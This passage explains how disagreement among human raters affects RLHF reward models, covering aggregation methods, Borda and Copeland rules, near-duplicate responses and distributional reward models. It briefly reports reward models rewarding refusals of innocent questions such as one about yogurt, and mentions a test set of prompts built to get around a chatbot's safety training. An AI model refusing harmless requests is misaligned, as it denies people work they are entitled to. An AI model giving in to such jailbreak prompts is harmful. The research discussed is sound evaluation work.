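Setting this to 0.68 gives q = 0.8, the rate assumed above for MultiPref. Two people with identical preferences would also agree on only 68% of pairs, so their disagreement on the other 32% would not be evidence of different values. Two people with opposite preferences would agree on 32%. If different raters agreed on 60% of pairs, the share s of pairs on which they had the same underlying preference would satisfy 0.68s + 0.32(1 − s) = 0.60. That gives s ≈ 78%, so their preferences would differ on about 22% of pairs, although their labels differed on 40%.

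Careful raters can still give unstable ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 checks, so they were clearly paying attention. When they saw ordinary pairs again after a long delay, they repeated their exact overall score in only 16 of 24 cases, although the average change was a third of a point.

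Raters may also contradict themselves because they have no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored an identical response more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that in 25 of these cases the content gave no real basis for a preference. For example, one person scored the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, people seemed to form a view on the spot. One rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

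Removing inconsistent raters can shift the result in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random answers may explain part of the gap, since they pull the average rating of a clearly harmful prompt towards the middle. A developer who applies such a filter should still check whose judgments it removes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the reward model.

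When a prompt doesn't make clear what the user wants, raters have to guess. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a manual analysis of disagreements in two preference datasets, lists underspecified prompts as one common cause, along with different tastes in format and disagreements about refusals. A developer can test for this by giving some raters the original prompt and others a version with the missing detail, such as the person's age in a question about someone who took a painkiller. If agreement is much higher with the added detail, the raters had been interpreting the original prompt differently.

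The rating question can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking the same raters again won't reveal this, because each can apply their own definition consistently. The developer has to ask raters what they took the word to mean, or check whether groups respond differently to items that should measure the same thing.

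Forcing raters to choose between two answers makes them appear to have a preference even when they are indifferent. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people each judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Without the tie option, some of those ties would have become votes for the answer the other rater rejected.

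Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three AI responses was acceptable, instead of asking them to compare the responses. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts on local and often sensitive subjects. For 85 prompts (79%), more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three participants. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Training on only the top response would treat the other acceptable response as a rejected one.

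The 79% is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgments, but the 79% doesn't show that the responses reflected different cultural viewpoints. The evidence for that interpretation is the participants' written reasons, which Chua and colleagues illustrate with selected examples. In a simpler case, a rater can defend either 1957 or 1963 as the year of Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

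A "both acceptable" answer can also hide a preference, since raters may accept two responses and still clearly prefer one. A developer who wants to know about quality as well as acceptability should ask raters both whether each response is acceptable and which one they prefer.

**Different values.** Once the other explanations look unlikely, the developer can compare groups, because a near-even split can come from groups with clear and opposing majorities rather than from widespread indecision. One example is a 2024 youth survey by the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organization. According to Chua and colleagues, respondents split 49% to 48% over whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups, or to treat all races and religions equally. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents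 favoured equal treatment.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a similar pattern in a dataset of labelled tweets. Overall agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But many demographic groups had high agreement among their own members, and their answers differed significantly from the majority's. Comparing demographic groups can only find divisions that the developer thought to ask about. The rate of majority cycles, which a later section covers, can reveal factions without demographic data.

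Muhumuza and colleagues ran another test on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social-media posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The raters had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. If two raters disagreed because one had misread the post, their highlights should differ. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of words both raters had highlighted by the number either had. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be chance. Some pairs highlighted identical words and still chose different labels.

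This makes misreading an unlikely explanation for most of the split. The raters may have disagreed about where offence becomes hatred, but with three raters per post and no demographic data, Muhumuza and colleagues can't tell whether that disagreement comes from culture, personal values or an unclear definition.

### What 1,095 raters disagreed about

Ali and colleagues compared groups of raters and then trained models on their judgments. They recruited people from the United States and Germany through the online research platform Prolific and removed about a quarter of them for failed attention checks, rushed answers or suspicious patterns. The remaining 1,095 participants each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness. They gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, and about three people rated each response. All the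 prompts were about gender. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

People who rated the same response gave it different scores 85.3% of the time. The rate ranged from 84.5% for sensitivity to 86.2% for helpfulness. These figures count any difference on a five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree", so they don't show that 85% of the responses provoked serious conflict. By this measure, three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time.

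Some of the differences were between groups of raters. The researchers describe men as rating responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the figure comes from an odds ratio, which compares the odds of something in two groups. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column below uses each ratio to show roughly what share of one group would agree that a response had the quality if 50% of the comparison group agreed.

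| Group and comparison group | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black, White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black, White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
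| Aged 51–60, aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Within each gender, political and ethnic group that the researchers later used for training, agreement about toxicity was modest (0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement). Knowing a rater's gender or politics therefore helps to predict averages, but it helps little in predicting how that person will judge a particular response.

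The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, scored their outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as present or absent. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Liberals' ratings produced emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher than conservatives', and White raters' produced scores 0.046 higher than Black raters'. The choice of raters affected the models, but these scores don't show that one group's ratings produced better models, because GPT-4o-mini's definition of emotional awareness may be closer to liberal and White raters'.

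The largest differences came from how the researchers combined the ratings. They trained on five versions of the toxicity data and compared each result with the original model.

| Training labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating per response | 0.146 |
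| Only responses with full consensus | 0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But keeping all ratings almost certainly also made the dataset larger, which could have helped. They don't give the number of training pairs for each version, but there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings and only 1,761 responses. Averaging the ratings is a fairer comparison with majority voting because it also produces one label per response. Averaging did about 45% better, so extra data is unlikely to explain most of the advantage of keeping all ratings.

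A more likely explanation is that majority voting loses information when three people use a five-point scale. Often no two of them choose the same point, and the method then picks one rating at random, which would explain why it barely beat using a single rater. Full consensus probably did worst partly because it discarded about 85% of the responses.

Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. Training on five-point ratings reduced it by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198, which makes the five-point scale about 22% more effective than the binary one. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging the original answers, and dropped neutral ratings from the binary version. People might answer differently if they saw only two options. Coarser scales also leave more responses tied, and DPO needs one response to rank above another, so some of the five-point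 scale's benefit may come from having more usable pairs.

Ali and colleagues also trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together by merging the comparisons for both. This reduced toxicity by 0.159, less than the 0.243 from training on toxicity alone, and hardly changed emotional awareness. The training method made a larger difference, as a reinforcement learning method called GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020 on the merged data.

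All these results measure average toxicity. Preserving minority ratings may have made the models less toxic, but the experiment didn't test whether the raters, including those in the minority, preferred the resulting models. The experiment also covered a narrow subject and used small models, so the same percentages may not hold for a general-purpose assistant.

### Turning a 60–40 split into a label

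Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B on a five-point scale, where 5 means A is much better and 1 means B is much better. Sixty choose 5 and 40 choose 1. The table shows the label each method produces and how much higher a Bradley–Terry reward model would score A than B if it learned from this pair alone.

| Method | Label | Learned lead for A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A is better | As large as the penalty on scores allows |
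| Rounded mean | 3, "about the same" | 0 |
| Full consensus | None, because the pair is dropped | None |
| Soft label | 60% A, 40% B | 0.41 |
| All ratings kept | 60 votes for A, 40 for B | 0.41 |

Majority voting makes this pair look the same as one that A won 100–0. It also changes which voting rule the reward model follows, as the next section explains. The mean rating is 3.4, which rounds to "nearly equal", a rating that none of the 100 people gave. A mean works better when ratings cluster around the middle. Requiring full consensus removes the pairs on which people disagree, so the reward model has to extrapolate to them from easier cases.

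The soft label and the full set of ratings lead to the same score difference, ln(60/40), because both contain the same proportions. They differ when some pairs have more raters than others. If the ratings are kept separate, a pair with ten ratings counts ten times as much in training as a pair with one, unless the developer adjusts the weights. Separate ratings also preserve who gave each one, which a developer needs to know to compare groups or train a model that serves them differently.

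With few raters, every label depends partly on chance. If three people are drawn at random from a population split 60–40, the minority's choice will win the vote 35% of the time. With 25 people, it will still win 15% of the time. When all three people agree, they will have chosen the less popular response 23% of the time. Soft labels from three people are also imprecise, since they can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, but over many similar pairs they average out to the right proportion.

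Muhumuza and colleagues compared three ways of training BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on HateXplain. They trained one version on majority labels and another on soft labels. A third learned to predict each of 106 raters' labels separately and then averaged the predictions. On posts where the raters had all agreed, the models matched the label 80% to 83% of the time. On disputed posts, the version trained on majority labels scored 57.9%, the soft-label version 57.7% and the rater-by-rater version 54.5%.

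The researchers conclude that better training can't fix a contested label, and that developers should instead change the rating task, such as by replacing the line between "hate" and "offensive" with a graded scale. But they measured accuracy against the majority label, so a model got no credit for predicting the minority's view. Their results on confidence are more informative. When the models were wrong about posts on the border between hate speech and offensive speech, average confidence was 71% for the majority-label version, 65% for the soft-label version and 50% for the rater-by-rater version. Keeping the disagreement in the labels made the models less certain where people were divided, though it did not help them predict the majority label.

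A developer who stores every rating can calculate any of the other labels later, but one who stores only a majority or a mean can't recover the ratings. Jha had to leave out HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, because its creators published only combined scores without identifying the raters. They had also removed samples with high disagreement, according to *Diverging Preferences*, so the released data can't be used to measure how often raters disagreed.

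## What a single reward model does with pooled ratings

A developer who keeps every rating still has to turn split votes into one ranking of responses. Fitting a pooled reward model does this. If the model can give each response any score and raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century.

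### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's order

Take one prompt with n candidate responses. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b, counting a tie as half a vote for each. The Borda score of a is its average share against the other candidates:

B(a) = Σ p(a, b) / (n − 1), summing over every response b except a

Election officials usually compute it by awarding n − 1 points for a first place, n − 2 for a second, and so on down to zero. Dividing the total by the maximum possible gives the same number.

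Fitting chooses the scores r that minimize the loss. Each pair of responses contributes

−p(a, b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) × log σ(r(b) − r(a))

At the minimum, the derivative of the total loss with respect to each score is zero. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), which equals σ(−t). Using this, the derivative of the pair's contribution with respect to r(a) simplifies to

σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)

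This is the share of votes that the model predicts for a against b, minus the share that a actually received. Adding these differences over all of a's opponents and setting the sum to zero gives the first-order condition:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b) = (n − 1) × B(a)

The model may be wrong about individual pairs, but its predicted votes for each response must add up to that response's actual total.

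Since σ(0) = ½, adding ½ to both sides adds a comparison of a with itself to the left side. The left side then equals f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all n responses b. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

The penalty that keeps scores finite when raters are unanimous doesn't change the order. It adds (λ/2) × r(a)² to the loss for each response, which adds λt to f, so f still increases with t.

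Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it, and Daniels and Jech restated it. Zermelo and these later writers all assumed that the votes came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues published something close to the modern theorem in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the theorem for comparisons with hidden context, so it covers both pooled raters and pooled objectives. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers can end up using Borda's rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

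*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the result holds for unrestricted reward functions, whereas a real reward model computes its scores from shared features of the text. If a developer samples the candidate responses from a model that produces some kinds more often than others, the common kinds count for more in the average, so near-duplicates can affect the outcome.

### The 51–49 vote

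In the painkiller example, 51 raters rank the full answer F over the partial answer P over the refusal R, and 49 rank P over R over F. F gets 51% against each of the others, so its Borda score is 0.51. P gets 49% against F and 100% against R, for a score of 0.745. R gets 49% against F and 0% against P, for a score of 0.245. P has the highest Borda score, even though a majority of raters rank F first.

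With F's fitted score set to zero, P's is about 0.71 and R's about −0.80. The table compares the model's predictions with the votes.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| P against F | 49% | 67% |
| P against R | 100% | 82% |
| F against R | 51% | 69% |

All three predictions are off by 18 percentage points, but the totals are right. P's two shares add up to 149% in both columns.

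No set of scores could match all three votes. To match F's two 51–49 wins, the model would have to score F above P and R by the same small amount. P and R would then have equal scores, so the model would predict an even split between them, although every rater prefers P to R. The best fit instead raises P's score and lowers R's, which wrongly puts P ahead of F.

A larger network wouldn't solve this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks when the model represents text in more detail. The other comes from forcing inconsistent vote shares onto a single scale, and it can grow as the model distinguishes more responses. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate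 level of detail. That probably reflects limited data, imperfect training or the limits that the paper's theory places on scores. With unlimited data and no such limits, extra detail couldn't worsen the best possible fit, because a model could ignore it.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies P's lead. If the three answers start out equally likely, the trained policy gives P 58% of the time, F 29% and R 13% when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it gives P 99.9% of the time.

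The majority winner and the Borda winner can differ only when the votes don't fit a Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when votes fit this model, the response with the highest reward is also the majority winner.

### How majority labels change the winner

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting. In the painkiller example, F's two narrow wins then count as 100–0 victories. Each response's Borda score on the altered data is the share of opponents it beats, so the responses are ranked by their number of head-to-head wins, which is known as Copeland's rule. F has two wins, P has one and R has none, so F now comes first. This step has changed the answer that the model learns to give, though the developer may have thought of it as removing noise.

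In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model fitted to majority labels follows Copeland's rule. If a majority of raters prefers one response to each of the others, that response therefore gets the top score. They recommend majority labels when several raters judge each pair.

The drawback is instability when votes are close. If two of the 51 raters switched to the other ranking, F would lose 49–51 to both P and R and fall from first place to last. Under Borda, the same switch would only lower F's score from 0.51 to 0.49 and raise P's from 0.745 to 0.755.

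Xiao and colleagues also argue that most existing datasets already behave this way. Usually only one rater judges each pair, so the label is all or nothing, and they think this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. But one rater's choice can differ from the majority's. Suppose a different rater, picked at random, judges each of the three painkiller pairs. F wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time, P wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts and responses at once. Over enough of them, single votes should average out to the population's shares, and the fit should move back towards Borda's order.

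An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, try to make the voting rule an explicit choice by changing the loss. For a single pair, the standard loss always puts the majority's choice ahead, and Borda's influence appears only when one set of scores has to fit many pairs. Their Copeland-style loss levels off once the gap between two scores is large, so a landslide counts for little more than a clear win. This loss needs a penalty to keep scores finite, and the size of the penalty affects the result. On the painkiller votes, a weak penalty puts F first and a strong one puts P first. The researchers prove that the loss puts each pair, taken alone, in the majority's order, but this doesn't guarantee Copeland's order when one set of scores has to fit all the pairs.

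### When to favour the compromise

Borda's rule favours P because every rater ranks it first or second. Halpern and colleagues write that the rule favours broad acceptability over depth of support and ranks polarizing responses lower. This is useful when a developer has to give everyone the same answer and many people would strongly object to the alternative, as the 49 may object to F.

A single reward model can also override a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons and blue wins six, so Borda, which counts these wins, picks red even though most people's favourite is blue.

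In the painkiller example, F would need more than two-thirds of the raters to win under Borda. If the developer adds more candidates that every rater ranks below P, and F's opponents still rank F last, the threshold rises. This happens because P gains points from every rater for beating the added responses, even though nobody would have chosen them. With n candidates, F needs a share above (n − 1)/n, which is 90% when there are ten.

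Halpern and colleagues report that critics of Borda's rule also fault it for favouring bland answers over distinctive ones. Compromise is especially hard to defend when raters disagree about a fact. If half of them believe a true statement and half a false one, a vague reply may offend nobody and still be less useful than the true statement.

Whether P deserves to win depends on how much people like their second choice. With three candidates, Borda's points are 2, 1 and 0, so the rule treats every second choice as halfway between the best and the worst. In the earlier example with scores out of 10, the 51 raters who preferred F gave P a 9 in one case and a 1 in the other. Borda undervalues P in the first case and overvalues it in the second, and we can't tell from the rankings which case applies.

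The compromise loses this advantage when the conflict is between objectives that rank the responses in opposite orders. Suppose every rater ranks F over P over R for helpfulness and R over P over F for harmlessness. If 60% of the pooled comparisons are about helpfulness, the Borda scores are 0.6 for F, 0.5 for P and 0.4 for R. If 40% are about helpfulness, the order reverses and the refusal wins. The number of comparisons collected for each objective acts as a weight, whether or not the developer intended it to. Across the three batches of Anthropic's 2022 data, about 73% of comparisons were about helpfulness.

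### Losing the strength of preferences

The college-admissions chatbot shows what happens when a minority cares much more than the majority. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families, and mentioning the grant makes the reply worse by 1 unit for each of them. For the other 20% it makes the reply better by 10 units. The average user gains

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units

but the vote goes 80–20 against mentioning the grant. A pooled reward model fitted to this pair puts the reply without the grant ahead by ln(80/20), or about 1.4.

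Siththaranjan and colleagues use percentiles to explain how Borda scores differ from average value. Borda replaces the value each person places on a response with its percentile among the candidates for that person, then averages the percentiles. If two people each have a favorite response, the two favorites count the same, even if one is only slightly better than the rest and the other changes someone's life. Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be a safeguard, since a rule that gives extreme preferences their full weight might let a small group with extreme views control the outcome.

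Borda can reject the response with the highest average value even when a majority prefers it. In another of their examples, response A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and beats both alternatives 60–40. Borda still picks B, with a score of 0.65 to A's 0.60, because B beats C 90–10.

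Pooling doesn't always go wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, Borda's order matches the order of average value if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every response. Problems arise when some responses divide people much more than others do, as the grant information does.

Inconsistent choices can also reveal how much people care. Suppose each student's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so those who care little choose almost at random. If richer students lose 0.1 and poorer ones gain 1, the grant version wins about 53% of votes. With the original loss of 1 and gain of 10, it wins only about 42%. At those stakes, the poorer students already vote for it nearly every time, so caring more can't add to their votes.

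*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* gives a more general reason for optimism. Its theoretical analysis finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the training responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Average usefulness can be high even when a minority loses a lot, so this result doesn't settle whether the chatbot is fair to poorer students.

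### Why more comparisons don't recover average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, using only two responses, that collecting more votes can't solve the problem in general. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. If people always choose the response they value more, both populations split 50–50. Any method that uses only the votes must rank A and B the same way for both populations, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

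The same problem arises with a single rater when a model has to trade better replies on one prompt for worse replies on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that slightly improves the style of two other replies. The second model wins two comparisons to one, although the medical correction matters far more. They prove that no training method based only on comparisons can always find the most preferred model.

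One proposal is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and from Anthropic's dataset. The raters said this took about 6–10% longer per example than an ordinary comparison. Training on the amounts gave better results on preference benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than training on comparisons alone.

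Whitfill and Slocum also tested how well the two models predicted amounts on held-out examples. The model trained on amounts had 56% less squared error than the one trained on comparisons. They take this as evidence that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't recover strength of preference from votes. However, only the model trained on amounts had learned to predict them, and part of the gap may come from a difference in scale.

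Money is also a poor way to compare people. The students who need the grant most may be the least able to pay for information about it. Whitfill and Slocum partly address differences between raters by dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. But this gives every rater the same spread, which removes real differences in how much people care. They say they aim to learn one developer's preferences across prompts, so they don't claim to solve the conflict between people.

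Other questions can help without using money. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out what types of rater exist and how common each type is. In a divided population, people who prefer the full answer on one prompt tend to prefer it on another, a pattern that doesn't appear in an indifferent population. This only works if the developer records which answers came from the same rater. Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can also reveal more, and the time they take to choose may indicate how strong their preference is.

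For the admissions chatbot, the developer could ask users how much the grant information would affect their plans, and compare the answers of richer and poorer students. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh one student's need against another's inconvenience.

### Detecting hidden context in helpful and harmless ratings

If the developer didn't record the context, the votes may still contain traces of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s. It gives the probability that A beats B as

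Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second, categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

The spread can be inferred from a pattern across many pairs, but not from a single pair. A response that wins about half its comparisons against both strong and weak opponents probably has a wide spread of values. In a simulation, the method correctly assigned large spreads to the options whose value depended on a hidden coin flip.

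The researchers then tested it on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. In their first attempt, the models could use the shortcut described earlier, because the prompts indicated which objective the raters had used. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment therefore tested a conflict that the researchers had deliberately strengthened, and half of the labels came from GPT-3.5.

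For the safety test, the researchers used 187 prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, each with one safe response and one harmful response. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The cautious variants rank each response by the 1st percentile of its estimated scores instead of the mean.

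| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

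The model trained only on harmlessness was almost always right about the harmful responses but no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The standard combined model judged helpfulness fairly well but scored the harmful response higher on 47 of the 187 prompts. The best cautious variant cut that to 25 with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Both new models, which estimate a range of scores, did worse than the standard one until the researchers switched to the 1st percentile of that range.

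Ranking responses by a low percentile of their scores is cautious, and it works here because a harmful but helpful response has a wide spread of scores. Suppose its scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a safe refusal's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ranking by the mean picks the harmful response. Ranking by the 1st percentile picks the refusal. In a normal distribution, that percentile is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which gives the harmful response about −1.5 and the refusal about 0.5.

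The same rule can hurt a minority when the conflict is between people. Even if the model estimated everyone's values perfectly, the 1st percentile for mentioning the grant would be −1, the loss to a richer student, while leaving it out would score 0. The cautious model would therefore leave it out, even though mentioning it has the higher average value. Before using the method, a developer needs to find out why a response has a wide spread, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading such responses.

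Explained variance, or r², can serve as a diagnostic for a whole dataset. It is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores within each one, and a low value suggests that hidden context matters. For the mean-and-spread model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. It was lowest on the combined data in both models, but no single threshold separates single-objective data from mixed data, because 0.53 is the combined value in one model and the harmlessness value in the other. A developer therefore needs a comparison dataset with a known single objective, which may not exist if nobody recorded the context.

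Later researchers have built on this experiment, though not always independently. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses a similar test to compare several methods, but its standard reward model is the one Siththaranjan and colleagues had already trained. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trains 54 new reward models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on single and mixed objectives, covering six model types and three random seeds. Repeated training matters because the original experiment gives only one figure for each method.

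*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found another problem with the harmlessness ratings. A reward model trained on them gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a separate reward model penalized the same refusals. The 3.7% figure for the harmlessness-only model may therefore partly reflect high scores for refusals of any kind. A new version of the 2023 experiment should include ordinary questions where one of the two responses is an unnecessary refusal.

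## Faults to check for in a pooled reward model

A pooled reward model inherits two weaknesses of Borda's rule. Near-duplicate responses can change the ranking, and raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Even when every rater prefers one response to another, the model can also score the preferred response lower, which never happens under Borda's rule. A developer can test for all three faults before using the model in training.

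### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose 60 raters prefer response A to response B and 40 prefer B to A, so A has the higher Borda score, 0.6 to 0.4. The developer then adds B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that every rater ranks just below B.

| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against B′ | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
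| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their preference between A and B. In the fitted reward model, A's reward goes from 0.41 above B's to 0.31 below it. Reinforcement learning magnifies the change. If the candidates start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained policy goes from choosing A 98% of the time to about 5%.

This reversal happens only if more than 80% of raters prefer B to B′. If they found the two equally good, A would stay first. But even exact copies can change the winner when there are more candidates. Suppose 70 raters rank the painkiller answers F over P over R, and 30 rank P over R over F. F leads P by 0.70 to 0.65. Adding a second copy of the refusal, R, raises P's score to 0.77 and leaves F's at 0.70, so P wins.

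Near-duplicates are common in preference data because a language model puts most of its probability on a few kinds of answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that repeated samples therefore tend to share the same substance and differ in phrasing, order or length. The number of versions of an answer depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, and is weak evidence of what people want. Software can easily merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

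In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that a reward model should give two sufficiently similar responses nearly the same score, and that adding one of them should barely change the scores of the others. They prove that the standard fit fails this test. Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and to weight each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights.

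If F, P and the pair of refusals each cover a third of the space, F and P each get a weight of 1/3 and each refusal gets 1/6. The refusals together count as much as one response, and F ranks first again. Procaccia and colleagues also ran a case study on a single prompt, with language models as the raters. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

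The guarantee assumes that vote shares change gradually as the responses change, so a vote between two near-identical responses should be close to even. B and B′ don't fit this assumption. With a weight of 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and B′, B still wins if more than 90% of raters prefer it to B′. Leaving out comparisons between near-duplicates would make A rank first again, but the model would no longer learn which wording is better. Changing the voting rule wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because even a maximal lottery, a randomized method covered later, is immune only to exact copies.

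Weighting also requires a measure of similarity, usually the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. Two dosage instructions that differ by one digit may have similar embeddings even though one is dangerous. A response far from all the others gets a large weight, whether or not it deserves one. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer has to specify which responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates.

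To test whether near-duplicate responses change how the model ranks the others, a developer can paraphrase one response to each prompt in a sample, collect votes on the paraphrases and refit the model. The original responses should stay in the same order. A version that needs no new votes is to remove near-duplicates from the existing data, refit the model and check whether the order of the remaining responses changes.

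### Overruled unanimity

If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred one always has the higher Borda score, so a reward model that follows Borda's order should also score it higher. But a real reward model calculates scores from shared features, so it can't change one score without changing others.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies linear social choice, a simple case in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Developers can build a reward model in a similar way, by removing a language model's last layer and training a single set of weights on the remaining features. The paper proves that the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses can produce weights that reverse a unanimous preference.

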